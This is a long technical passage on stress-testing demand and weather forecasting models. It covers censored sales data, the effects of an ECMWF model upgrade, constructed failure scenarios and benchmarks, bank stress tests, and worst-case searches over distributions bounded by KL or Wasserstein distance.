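The standard treatment for censored data is the Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin. It assumes that demand follows a particular distribution, usually the normal (bell-shaped) one, and looks for the mean and spread that make the records most probable. It handles the two kinds of day differently. A day with stock left over contributes f(y), the probability density of demand at the recorded sales y. A day that sold out contributes

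1 − F(c)

which is the probability that demand was at least as high as the stock c. The sold-out day therefore counts as evidence of "300 or more" instead of "300".

In the shop's first set of records, half the days show sales of 200 bottles and the other half show a sellout at 300. A normal Tobit model fitted to these records estimates average demand at about 284, much closer to the true 300 than the plain sales average of 250. The estimate is still too low because the model assumes demand follows a bell curve, while demand in this example takes only two values.

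*Tobit Exponential Smoothing, towards an enhanced demand planning* (Pedregal, Trapero and Holgado, 2024) built the same idea into exponential smoothing, a common forecasting method that gives recent observations more weight. The modified method considerably reduced the bias in tests on real and simulated data from airlines and supply chains. In the retail simulation in *Censored Data Forecasting*, a related model reduced lost sales while the retailer held less stock.

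Wang, Gu and colleagues instead estimated the missing sales for the hours when a product was out of stock, then trained the forecasting model on the completed records. The forecasts went from 7.4% too low to between 0.6% and 2.8% too high, depending on how the gaps were filled. For slow-selling products, where the raw data had caused little bias, some methods made the forecasts up to 9% too high. To check the estimates, they hid sales from hours when the product was in stock and used seven methods to reconstruct them. The best method's total was 1.4% too high and the worst's was about 60% too low, so a poor reconstruction can leave most of the bias in place.

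Customers who find an empty shelf may also go to a neighbouring supplier, which makes the first supplier's recorded demand too low and the neighbour's too high. *Diffusion-aware Censored Gaussian Processes for Demand Modelling* (2025) accounts for this transfer of excess demand. In tests on artificial data, where the true demand was known, its model estimated that demand better than a standard model fitted directly to the recorded values.

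All these methods work only if the analyst knows which records were capped and has some that were not. If a product sells out on every storm-warning day, the records show only that demand was at least as high as the stock. The Tobit model then has no best estimate, because a higher mean always fits at least as well. ERCOT's data from the nearly three days of cuts have the same weakness. Analysts have to estimate demand in those hours from other evidence, such as the relation between temperature and load before the cuts began.

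### When an upstream system changes

Recorded values can also change when someone upgrades the system that produces them. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that most AI weather models rely mainly on two ECMWF products, the ERA5 reconstruction of past weather and the operational analysis. The operational analysis estimates the current state of the atmosphere, and the AI models start their forecasts from it. ECMWF produces it with its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which it upgrades regularly.

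An earlier upgrade to the IFS had already contributed to errors in ECMWF's own AI model, the AIFS. The model became operational in February 2025 and performed very well at first, but later it began to forecast blobs of physically impossible rain far from any weather system. ECMWF (2026) says the causes include a change in the starting values for soil moisture, which came with the upgrade.

Before the next upgrade, from version 49r1 to 50r1, ECMWF tested its effect on the AI models. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reports that the models were run from both versions of the analysis for the same two months, 21 January to 20 March 2026. Because the change was planned, both versions were available for identical weather. After a storm, there is no second set of records to show what the data would have looked like otherwise.

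The upgrade made the IFS's own forecasts more accurate. It had little effect on Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, but made GraphCast, Aurora and version 1.1 of the AIFS less accurate. The researchers scored forecasts of conditions higher in the atmosphere against the analysis each run had started from, so the reference changed along with the inputs. But they scored surface forecasts against weather stations and found a similar, if more variable, pattern.

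The three models that got worse had all been fine-tuned, meaning they were trained further on more recent data. ERA5 comes from the version of the IFS in use in 2016, so its typical values differ slightly from those of the current analysis. Fine-tuning on operational data adapts a model to that difference and improves its forecasts, but it also makes the model more sensitive to the exact analysis it receives. For example, if the old analysis typically puts the air over a stretch of Arctic sea ice at −20 °C and the new one puts it at −24 °C, a fine-tuned model that starts from −24 °C may drift back towards the −20 °C typical of its training data. A model trained only on ERA5 never closely matched either version, so the change reduces its accuracy less.

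Averages again hid part of the effect. GraphCast's mean error over the northern hemisphere hardly changed, but its forecasts for north-eastern Europe and Russia became colder and less accurate. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggest that the new treatment of sea ice may be the reason.

To repair the AIFS, ECMWF used five months of data from early versions of 50r1. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using this data. After a separate final round of training on the new data alone, the model either overfitted or failed to learn the new analysis, depending on how large a correction it made at each step. Mixing the new data with the older operational data in the last stages of training worked better, and version 2 of the AIFS uses this approach.

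When both versions of the AIFS start from the new analysis, version 2 is clearly better. Compared with version 1.1 running on the old analysis, version 2 improves on many measures over the first five days, but its errors for near-surface temperature in the Arctic are up to 30% larger. In that comparison, each version is scored against its own analysis, and the losses are less evident when the forecasts are scored against observations. Chantry and colleagues expect further gains from training on more than five months of new data, covering more of the year.

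When ECMWF introduced 50r1, it stopped real-time runs of the four models that other organisations had developed, rather than repairing them. The loss of accuracy in GraphCast and Aurora prompted the decision, but Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also give other reasons. Pangu-Weather and Aurora do not forecast rain or snow, the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet have released newer models, and several national weather services now publish their own AI forecasts. Anyone can still run the old models on ECMWF's open data, but those data now also come from the upgraded system.

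## Building disruption scenarios to test a model

Past disruptions are few, and they often damage the records a test would need. An engineer can still test a model before the next disruption by keeping a past one out of the training data, altering ordinary data to resemble one, or generating one with a simulator.

### Holding out a past event

An event hold-out tests the model on a disruption left out of its training data, so it requires usable records of at least one disruption. For a storm, the training data should also leave out the first few days after it ends, because the recent-demand inputs for those days still contain storm readings.

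Splitting the data by date can still leave a major disruption in the training set. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) trained a Texas demand model on data from 2018–2022 and tested it on 2024 and 2025. The test years include an Arctic outbreak, but Winter Storm Uri is in the training data. The results can show how a model trained on data from Uri handles a later cold spell, but not how a model without that data would have handled Uri. Testing that would require leaving February 2021 out of the training data and scoring the forecasts against an estimate of demand, because power cuts reduced the recorded load.

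The rule for choosing events also matters. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) set apart days whose demand curve's distance from the others was more than three standard deviations above average. This selects cases by their outcome, which again leads to the forecaster's dilemma. A rule based on weather avoids the problem, but it can be too mild. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) defines a heatwave as at least three days in a row above the 95th percentile for the month. Extreme periods made up 6.2–9.8% of its test hours, or 23 to 36 days a year. Uri was about 8 °C beyond that study's threshold, so a model's average performance over all such hours is a poor guide to its performance in a storm like Uri.

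In *R²Energy*, Sheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used China's official weather warnings to label rainstorms and heatwaves at 902 wind and solar stations. In Shanxi province, rainstorms cut the midday peak of solar output by more than half, while heatwaves raised it. Median wind output was 16% of capacity in normal weather, 27% in rainstorms and 10% in heatwaves. A single score for "extreme weather" would therefore mix conditions with opposite effects.

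Sheng and colleagues also discarded every test window with a missing or frozen reading, and gave the models reconstructed weather instead of a forecast. These choices isolate how well a model predicts power from weather, but they exclude faulty readings and forecast errors, two of the things most likely to go wrong in a storm.

Even a simple comparison of errors by period can be informative. In *Nonlinear and Heavy-Tailed Predictability in Transition-Energy Financial Markets* (2026), a standard linear model's typical error during the pandemic was 52% higher than its benchmark level for a solar-energy fund and 107% higher for an oil and gas fund. But an event hold-out can test a model only on events that have already happened, and only at the severity they reached. For example, one of the six datasets in R²Energy contains no rainstorms, so a hold-out from that dataset can't test how a model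 handles them.

For a time-series foundation model, only the developer could retrain it without the event. Zhao and colleagues argue that this would still matter even if the pretraining data included every kind of crisis, because fitting past extremes is different from anticipating new ones. They add that a correct forecast of a past crisis does not show whether the model learned the mechanism or memorized the record.

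Weather forecasting gives the objection some support. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, the AI ensemble FGN had better track scores than the European physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones from 2025. But the cyclone-removal experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that pretraining helps mainly with events that resemble something in the training data. It is hard to say which events those are. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that nobody can easily define the training distribution of a model that has seen so much. Since the objection is a prediction about how such models will behave, the way to check it is to test them on new scenarios.

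### Altering ordinary data with a failure operator

A constructed scenario starts from ordinary data, which are plentiful. The engineer writes a failure operator, an explicit function that turns them into data from a disruption. Zhao and colleagues propose that each test case should have five parts:

- the stressed input X̃, which the model receives;
- the stressed target Ỹ, the outcome that the forecast should match;
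- the scenario parameters Θ, such as the size and duration of a shock;
- the failure operator φ, which produces the stressed input from the ordinary one, X̃ = φ(X; Θ);
- a difficulty score δ, a single number that rises as the parameters become more severe.

The result is then a separate expected error for each setting of the parameters,

E[ℓ(f(X̃), Ỹ) | Θ]

instead of one average over whatever conditions the test data happened to contain. An operator can read off the error for a six-hour loss of sensors and compare it with the error for a twelve-hour loss.

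Zhao and colleagues sort failures into four families. The examples in the table apply them to electricity demand.

| | One variable | Several variables |
|---|---|---|
| Event with a start and an end | A meter reports a false surge for an hour | Two cities whose demand normally rises together move in opposite directions for a morning |
| Lasting regime change | The daily pattern of demand changes while many readings go missing | A faulty weather station distorts other estimates, which then disrupt further sensors |

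They also set four requirements for the parameters. An expert in the field should recognize each one as a real quantity, such as the rate of sensor failure. The parameters should combine, so that one test can include both a surge in demand and a loss of sensors. Each parameter should describe a cause, and increasing it should make the test predictably harder. The order in which scenarios are applied can matter. If demand is 6,000 MW, raising it by 10% and then subtracting 300 MW gives 6,300 MW, while subtracting first gives 6,270 MW.

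The proposal is a position paper with no experiments or benchmark of its own, and it does not specify how the rest of the data should respond when the engineer changes one variable. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) offers one method. It imposed an 11% fall on a European government bond index and let four other financial series respond according to relationships estimated from five years of data. This keeps the scenario consistent, but relationships estimated mostly on ordinary days may not hold in a crisis. For example, the usual gap between gas and oil prices did not hold during Winter Storm Fern.

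### A cold-weather scenario for the demand model

Suppose the coldest day in the region's records was a working day at −20 °C, on which demand peaked at 6,200 MW. The model has correctly learned that demand with offices open is 5,400 MW plus 40 MW for each degree below zero, and it extends this line to colder days. It averages the readings from 20 weather stations, and its software replaces any missing reading with the January average of −1 °C. The operator keeps 250 MW in reserve above the forecast, about 4% of demand. (All these numbers are invented.)

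The engineer starts from the record day and varies the severity s from 0 to 1. At full severity (s = 1), the temperature is 10 °C below the record, 20% of the stations are missing, and large customers cut their use by 300 MW. At half severity (s = 0.5), each change is half as large. The forecast depends only on the model's inputs. At full severity, 16 stations report −30 °C and the software enters −1 °C for the other four. The average is −24.2 °C, so the model forecasts 6,368 MW.

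To score that forecast, the engineer also has to assume a value for true demand, because no record shows what it would be. Each further degree of cold might add 40 MW as before, or 80 MW if heat pumps switch to a less efficient mode. The customers might make the planned cut, or they might make none at all, which would be a worse response than PJM's customers gave during Winter Storm Elliott. The table shows how far the forecast falls below true demand under each combination. A negative number means the forecast is too high.

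| Severity | Temperature | Forecast (MW) | 40 MW per degree, customers cut | 40 MW per degree, no cut | 80 MW per degree, customers cut | 80 MW per degree, no cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 °C | 6,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −22.5 °C | 6,257 | −32 | 43 | 68 | 143 |
| 0.5 | −25 °C | 6,304 | −54 | 96 | 146 | 296 |
| 0.75 | −27.5 °C | 6,341 | −66 | 159 | 234 | 459 |
| 1 | −30 °C | 6,368 | −68 | 232 | 332 | 632 |

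The operator plots each of the last four columns against severity and looks for the point where the curve crosses 250 MW. If heating demand rises at the old rate, neither curve reaches 250 MW. If it rises twice as fast, the shortfall exceeds the reserve at a severity of 0.79 (−27.9 °C) when customers cut their use, and at 0.43 (−24.3 °C) when they don't. The model and its inputs are the same in all four cases, so whether the model passes depends only on the assumption about true demand.

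Changing one part of the scenario at a time shows where the error comes from. At full severity, the missing stations make the forecast 232 MW too low, the faster rise in heating adds 400 MW to the shortfall, and customers' reduced use subtracts 300 MW from it. This is why Zhao and colleagues want tests to vary changes in the world separately from faults in the measurements. When heating rises at the old rate and customers cut their use, the forecast looks accurate only because the sensor fault offsets most of the effect of the cut.

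If the software filled each gap with the average of the working stations, the 232 MW error would disappear. In the worst column, the forecast would then stay within the reserve up to a severity of 0.63. The engineer could make this change without knowing how the heat pumps will behave.

The table shows how severe each scenario is, but the operator cannot tell from it whether a day at −25 °C comes once in twenty years or once in a thousand. The engineer also chose how the three changes grow together, so the table leaves out combinations such as a mild day with half the stations missing. A computer could search for such combinations automatically.

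Zhao and colleagues argue that a scenario is valid if it has the right structure, whether it is synthetic, like this one, or taken from the past. They note that developers of self-driving cars already test with constructed scenarios, and that real failures are scarce because they break the systems involved. The point about scarcity is convincing, since no hold-out set could provide five graded versions of the same storm. But this argument leaves open how an engineer would know that the structure is right.

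An engineer can partly check the operator by using it to rebuild a past storm. For Elliott, this means applying the operator to data from before the storm and seeing whether the model's errors resemble those that occurred during it. Passing this check is not enough, because the next storm can produce the opposite error, as Fern did after Elliott.

### Measures beyond average error

The scores in the table cover a single hour, but a storm lasts for days. Over that time, two forecasts with the same average error can have very different consequences. Zhao and colleagues suggest measuring the error at the peak, the time to recovery and the time outside the operating limits. They give no formulas and describe designing such measures as an open task, but simple definitions are possible.

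Let yₜ be demand in hour t, fₜ the forecast and R the reserve. The error at the peak is yₜ − fₜ in the hour of highest demand. The time outside the limit is the number of hours in which yₜ − fₜ is greater than R. If the operator prepares exactly fₜ + R of supply, the cost of that decision in each hour is

a · max(0, yₜ − fₜ − R) + b · max(0, fₜ + R − yₜ)

where a is the harm from each megawatt-hour that customers want but do not get, and b is the cost of each megawatt-hour of unused supply. The next table compares three forecasts for one storm day, with a reserve of 250 MW, a at $10,000 and b at $20. Each has an average error of 100 MW.

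| Forecast | Error at the peak | Hours outside the limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW too high all day | 100 MW too high | 0 | $168,000 |
| 100 MW too low all day | 100 MW too low | 0 | $72,000 |
| Exact for 18 hours, 400 MW too low for the 6 peak hours | 400 MW too low | 6 | $9.09 million |

The forecast that is 100 MW too low costs the least only because the reserve covers its error. Without the reserve, 2,400 MWh of demand would go unmet, at a cost of $24 million.

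Time to recovery is the number of hours from the end of the event until the error returns to its normal range and stays there for, say, a full day. The error has to stay there because one that swings from too high to too low passes briefly through the normal range. Models that use recent demand can be slow to recover. If yesterday's demand has a weight of one half, as in the earlier example, a 1,000 MW outage leaves the forecast 500 MW too low on the day after power returns, which is twice the reserve.

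The power industry already commonly uses a related measure, the share of forecasts whose error stays within a tolerance. Sheng and colleagues appear to use a tolerance of 25% of a station's capacity. (Their printed formula implies 75%, but their error figures rule that out.) For solar stations in Anhui province, one neural network's forecasts stayed within the tolerance 97.7% of the time an hour ahead and 93.7% a day ahead. The measure doesn't show when failures occur or how large they are. An operator would want to know whether the 2.3% of hour-ahead forecasts outside the tolerance were scattered over the year or concentrated in rainstorms.

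### Stress tests of published forecasters

The largest experiment of this kind is *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by the researchers behind the position paper and two others. It tested 21 forecasters on six datasets of electricity, transformer and weather readings. In each test, a model forecast the next 96 steps twice, once from the clean history and once from a version with a fault introduced. There were four types of fault at five levels of severity.

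A shock adds a spike or a temporary shift to the readings and distorts its timing. A dependency fracture adds a common event to related series, but with the wrong delays, sizes or directions. A regime change splits a series into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder, alters each from a chosen moment on, and deletes blocks of readings, mostly around the switch. In a cascade, one sensor drifts or sticks, and its error spreads to dependent series after a delay, then fades. The researchers placed each fault in the part of the history that mattered most to the forecast, so the tests are harder than they would be with faults at random times.

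The table shows the mean squared error of six models on clean data and the median increase under each fault.

| Model | Clean error | Shock | Fracture | Regime change | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS (neural network) | 0.449 | 6% | 0% | 15,300% | 465% |
| TimesFM (foundation model) | 0.516 | 8% | 1% | 87,200% | 10,200% |
| iTransformer (neural network) | 0.529 | 11% | 2% | 38,000% | 3,400% |
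| GRU (recurrent neural network) | 0.680 | 0% | 0% | 26% | 23% |
| LSTM (recurrent neural network) | 0.733 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 8% |
| Repeating the last value | 1.238 | 0% | 0% | 27,400% | 2,100% |

Error rose at least tenfold in 884 combinations of model, dataset and severity, all of them under regime changes or cascades. Across the 21 models, those that were more accurate on clean data tended to have larger relative increases in error (the rank correlation between clean-data accuracy and robustness was −0.54). Zhao and colleagues conclude that choosing a forecaster by its score on clean data can be worse than choosing at random.

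That conclusion is too strong. Dividing by a small clean error inflates the relative increase, which makes accurate models look worse. When the researchers compared the rankings for each fault separately, the correlation was above 0.92 for shocks and fractures and close to zero for regime changes and cascades. The clean score was therefore uninformative about the more severe faults, rather than misleading.

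A larger problem is that the operator in TS-Fault changes only the history, and forecasts are still scored against the original future, even after a regime change. Applied to the demand model's record day, this rule would keep true demand at 6,200 MW however cold the altered readings became. A model that ignored the temperature readings would score perfectly, while one that responded correctly to the cold would be marked wrong. This may explain much of the success of the GRU and the LSTM. Their internal states cannot grow beyond fixed limits, so extreme inputs move their forecasts only so far, which helps when the change in the readings is false but hurts when it is real.

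The faults were also very large. The target never changes, so the error of a forecast that repeats the last value measures how far the operator moved that value. At the highest severity, this forecast's mean squared error was about 284, which corresponds to a typical error of about 17. These datasets usually come in standardized units, and if these did, the last reading was off by around 17 standard deviations. A simple range check would catch many such readings before they reached the model.

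Keeping the target fixed makes more sense when only the sensors fail, since a broken thermometer does not change the weather. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested only this case in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*. They applied eight faults, including drift, noise, stuck sensors and missing data, to records of air quality, a wind turbine, an electrical transformer and road traffic. The faults were far milder than those in TS-Fault, with drift of at most 0.75 standard deviations and gaps covering at most half of the history. For each model, they divided the error under its worst fault by its error on clean data.

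The most accurate model on clean data was again not always the safest choice. For the wind turbine, two models were slightly more accurate than a GRU on clean data, but the GRU had the lowest error under its worst fault. The foundation model Chronos-2 had the largest relative increase in error on the transformer and traffic data. Its increase was small on the air-quality and turbine data, but it was no more accurate there than repeating the last value. Two different benchmarks have now found foundation models sensitive to faulty inputs. Neither tested a change in the outcomes, and *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* points out that corrupting a model's inputs cannot show how it fails when the process behind the data changes.

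### Whether developers will train for the test

Once a benchmark publishes its scenarios, developers can train their models to pass them without making the models more reliable overall. To reduce this risk, Zhao and colleagues propose publishing the types of parameter but keeping some combinations secret for the final test. They also argue that secret tests do not prevent such gaming and only make it harder to see.

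Results from Windmann and colleagues suggest that testing a model on secret faults would expose at least some overfitting to the published ones. They trained models on seven types of fault and tested them on eight related but different ones. This training consistently reduced the relative increase in error on the traffic data, but on the air-quality and turbine data it helped in some training runs and hurt in others. Training on one set of faults did not reliably help with another, so a model that had merely learned the published faults could well do worse on the secret ones.

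New combinations cannot correct a mistake that all the scenarios share. If the target never changes, a developer can do well on every secret combination by making the model ignore unusual readings. A utility that tests its own model faces a similar problem if it adjusts the model after each test and then repeats the same scenarios. To avoid this, it can set aside a few scenarios and use them only once, before approving the model.

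### Generating the event with a simulator

A simulator uses one set of rules about how the system works to generate complete data for an event, including both inputs and outcomes. The engineer supplies the starting conditions and settings but does not have to guess the target separately, as the cold-weather scenario required. A simulator of the region's buildings and heaters would calculate demand at −30 °C from the insulation and equipment in each home.

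In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to turn a real storm into one that never happened. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They then calculated which small changes to the atmosphere's initial state would push the simulated storm towards the path of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered Fiona followed a similar path, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's, a sign of a more intense storm. They found similar outcomes for four other Atlantic hurricanes. A utility could use such a storm to test its forecasts of demand and damage, but the storm's plausibility depends on the weather model that produced it.

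Economic simulators rely on less settled laws. In *FinStressTS*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 30 artificial financial markets from six mechanisms, including sudden regime switches and jumps that trigger further jumps. Because they wrote the rules, they could change one mechanism at a time, which is impossible with real markets. Among the 15 models they compared, simple linear ones usually predicted the next value better than large neural networks.

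Much of this result reflects how little there was to predict. The score is the average absolute error divided by the standard deviation of the test data. Always forecasting the average would score 0.798 on normally distributed noise. In the basic market with changing volatility, the simplest linear model did only slightly better than that, at 0.797, and two modern neural networks did slightly worse, at 0.807 and 0.810.

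The same score can make a severe scenario look easy. The linear model scored 0.770 in a market with heavy-tailed shocks and a seemingly much better 0.504 in the one labelled "worst-case tails". Rare, huge shocks raise the standard deviation much more than the average error. If 99 errors have a size of 1 and one has a size of 50, the average is 1.49, while the standard deviation of errors centred on zero is about 5.1. The one large error lowers the ratio of average to standard deviation from 1 to 0.29. Engineers comparing severities should therefore measure errors in fixed units, such as megawatts or dollars.

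Forecasts of the full range of outcomes were more revealing. DeepAR, a neural network that predicts a bell curve of varying width, had the best score in 24 of the 30 markets. A more flexible model scored better in some markets with regime switches, where the next value may come from either of two quite different regimes and a single bell curve fits neither. These were also the markets where more training data kept improving the models that forecast a single value. A simulator can generate any number of regime switches, but the engineer has to choose how often they occur and how long each regime lasts, with only a handful of real crises as a guide.

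## Searching for the worst plausible case

A hand-built scenario tests only what the engineer thought of. An engineer can instead ask which plausible change in the data would make the model fail. A computer can search for that change once someone has defined "plausible" and "fail". Plausibility is usually a limit on how far the changed data may lie from the reference distribution, which is the distribution of past records. The severity of a failure is the model's average loss on the changed data.

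### Stress tests of banks

Banks have the longest experience with this problem. In a stress test, a bank estimates how much it would lose in a scenario such as a deep recession. Siemsen and Vilsmeier (2018), in a discussion paper for Germany's central bank, call such tests a major tool for judging how much capital banks need. The main official tests in the United States and the European Union have typically relied on a single adverse economic scenario.

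Critics often say that people who write scenarios tend to repeat the last crisis. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) warn in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* that this bias leaves out harmful events that are plausible but have not yet happened. They also describe the opposite mistake, a scenario so far-fetched that managers don't know whether to act on it. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, had partly anticipated the criticism in 2005, when it told banks to also develop their own tests based on whatever would be most adverse for their portfolios. That is reasonable, but each bank still has to find its own worst case.

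Breuer and colleagues proposed a systematic search. They measure how implausible a scenario r is by its Mahalanobis distance from the expected values μ:

√((r − μ)ᵀ · Cov⁻¹ · (r − μ))

Here r lists the values of the risk factors, such as economic output (GDP) and interest rates, and Cov is their covariance matrix, which records how much each factor varies and how the factors move together. The distance is roughly a number of standard deviations. It is smaller when the factors move together as usual than when they move against their usual pattern. The search is for the lowest expected profit among all scenarios within a chosen distance.

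They tried this on portfolios of loans worth €1 million, in euros or Swiss francs, to borrowers with weaker (B+) or stronger (BBB+) credit ratings. For comparison, they used a hand-picked scenario, at a distance of 5.42, in which GDP shrinks by 3%. The table shows the bank's expected profit in euros.

| Loans | Expected scenario | GDP shrinks by 3% | Worst case at the same distance |
|---|---|---|---|
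| Francs, B+ | 16,001 | 15,950 | −98,101 |
| Francs, BBB+ | 15,999 | 15,870 | −95,591 |
| Euros, B+ | 16,000 | 14,249 | 13,291 |
| Euros, BBB+ | 16,000 | 15,811 | 15,626 |

The recession hardly affected the franc loans, but a sharp rise in the franc threatened them because it increases what borrowers owe in euros and makes more of them default. The loss of about 11% of the portfolio exceeded the 8% that the bank had to hold as capital. Testing one factor at a time would also have understated the possible loss. For the B+ franc loans at a distance of 4, the separate effects of the factors added up to only about 66% of the worst-case loss, and the rest came from the factors moving together.

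The search only partly overcomes the bias towards history, contrary to what Breuer and colleagues say. It can reach values that have never occurred, but it measures their plausibility with a covariance matrix from an economic model whose parameters are estimated from past data.

In a reverse stress test, a bank specifies a ruinous loss and then looks for plausible conditions that would cause it (*Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, 2026). *The quickest way to lose the money you cannot afford to lose* presents a method for finding the most likely combination of risk factors behind a given loss. For Summer and Breuer (2019), the key question of all bank stress testing is how to find plausible scenarios that could seriously damage a bank (*Systematic and Systemic Stress Tests*).

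### The worst average error within a given distance

The same idea works for whole distributions, which suits a forecasting model better, since an operator cares about its errors over many days. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, define a portfolio's risk as the highest expected loss over all distributions close enough to the estimated one. One way to measure closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy. If the reference distribution P gives each kind of day a probability p, and a changed distribution Q gives it q, the divergence is the sum over all kinds of day

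D(Q‖P) = Σ q · ln(q/p)

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as Q puts more weight on days that are rare under P. All distributions with a divergence of at most r form a "ball" of radius r around P. The worst-case expected loss is the highest average loss in that ball:

max E_Q[ℓ], over all Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ r

Trying every possible Q would be hopeless, but an equivalent problem, called the dual, has only one unknown number, λ:

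min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ · ln E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)] }

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives this dual. The dual takes an average over the reference distribution, so the engineer needs only the losses already on record. The worst-case distribution multiplies the weight of each record by a factor proportional to e^(ℓ/λ), so records with larger losses count for more. A larger radius means a smaller λ, which shifts more weight to the records with the largest losses.

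The demand model from the running example has an error of 2% on ordinary days and 12% on disruption days, which make up 1% of the reference data. Raising their share to 5% has a divergence of

0.05 · ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.99) = 0.080 − 0.039 = 0.041

and lifts the average error to 0.95 · 2% + 0.05 · 12% = 2.5%. With r = 0.041, the dual formula gives the same 2.5%, at a λ of about 6.1.

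| Share of disruption days | Days per year | Divergence | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 4 | 0 | 2.1% |
| 5% | about 18 | 0.041 | 2.5% |
| 20% | 73 | 0.43 | 4.0% |
| 100% | 365 | 4.6 | 12.0% |

If the operator's tolerance is 4%, the smallest change that makes this model fail has a divergence of 0.43. The competing model B, with errors of 1.9% on ordinary days and 20% on disruption days, reaches 4% when disruption days make up 11.6% of the total, a divergence of 0.18. Model B had a slightly better average on past data, but a much smaller change makes it fail.

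### Letting only part of the data change

A search over all possible changes may return an implausible worst case. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) describes a method that lets the user hold some variables fixed and choose a share of the data. The method then finds the subset of that size with the highest average loss. For the demand model, the worst 5% of days consists of all the disruption days (1% of all days) and some ordinary ones (4%). Disruption days are a fifth of this subset, so its average error is again 4.0%.

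They tested a model that diagnoses sepsis, using 10,000 emergency patients from one hospital. They kept the patients' demographics and the rate of sepsis fixed, and varied only doctors' decisions to order a laboratory test. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at this hospital and 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. The worst-case 39% of the first hospital's patients also had a 23% ordering rate, and the model's accuracy on them roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

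This is rare evidence that a worst-case search can anticipate a real change, but it comes from a single comparison between two hospitals in the same health network. The researchers could pick out the 39% subset only because they knew the second hospital's ordering rate, and someone preparing for a storm would not know the equivalent figure.

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object that it is often hard to choose a plausible size for the subset. In the worst 20% of their simulated version of the testing example, every healthy patient gets the test and no sick patient does. They propose instead changing a specified mechanism by a limited amount. For a yes-or-no event with probability c, they add the change δ to the log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)).

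In the earlier demand example, closures affected 10% of working days at −10 °C. The forecast missed by 60 MW on open days and 540 MW on closed ones, or 108 MW on average. Adding δ = 1 to the log-odds of a closure raises its probability to 23% and the average error to 171 MW. To run this test for concept drift, the engineer needs records of past closures, even though the model does not use them.

Thams and colleagues tried their method on a classifier that identifies gender from artificial images of faces. They let 31 parameters vary, such as how common baldness is among older women. The worst small shifts they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. They also searched by directly reweighting the records, which found milder shifts but overstated the damage, predicting an accuracy of 82.1% when the true figure was 88.9%. A search for the lowest estimated accuracy tends to pick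 a shift for which the estimate happens to be too low, so engineers should check the result on data the search did not use.

### Events that the reference data do not contain

No distribution in a KL ball can give probability to an event that has zero probability under the reference distribution, because the ratio q/p, and with it the divergence, would be infinite. When the reference distribution is the list of past days, the search can therefore only reweight those days. If the coldest of them was −20 °C, no finite radius will produce a day at −25 °C. The average error also cannot exceed the largest error on record.

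Subbaswamy and colleagues state the same limit for their own method, which cannot reliably estimate a model's performance in intensive care from emergency-department data alone. Thams and colleagues' shifts change only the frequency of what is already in the data. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) also changes only frequencies. It tests models of physiological signals by reweighting held-out records to remove or reverse the link between the label and the record's source. This works only if the data contain every combination of label and source that the test requires.

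Adding a second measure of distance does not allow new events if the KL divergence remains part of the limit. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) limits a weighted sum of the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance. A limit on the Wasserstein distance alone would allow new events, but the paper proves that every distribution within the combined limit consists of reweighted past observations, however small the weight on the KL divergence.

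One way around the limit is to replace the list of past days with a smooth curve that gives every temperature some probability. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, search all distributions within a set KL divergence of a reference distribution of risk factors. If the reference distribution is a smooth curve, the search can reach values nobody has seen. But the answer then depends on the assumed shape of the curve's tail, as in extreme value theory.

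Another way is to add constructed scenarios to the reference data. The engineer then has to assume both the outcome and a starting probability. Suppose the new scenario is a day at −30 °C. If the engineer gives it a starting probability of one in 10,000, raising that to 1% produces a divergence of 0.036. If the starting probability is one in a million, the divergence is 0.082. Whether the scenario falls inside the ball can therefore depend on the probability the engineer assumed.

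### Moving records to new values

In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the records must move to turn one into the other. For example, making 1% of days 5 °C colder gives a distance of 0.05 °C, and a day recorded at −20 °C can become one at −25 °C.

This requires deciding which movements count as equally large. Making every day 0.05 degrees colder counts as the same distance as the change above, though no operator would notice it. If wind also varies, someone has to decide how many kilometres per hour count the same as one degree.

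Like the cold-weather scenario, the search requires an assumption about the outcome. In that scenario, with all stations working, the model forecasts 6,400 MW at −25 °C. This forecast appears 200 MW too high if the moved record keeps its old outcome of 6,200 MW, but it is 200 MW too low if demand rises twice as fast as before.

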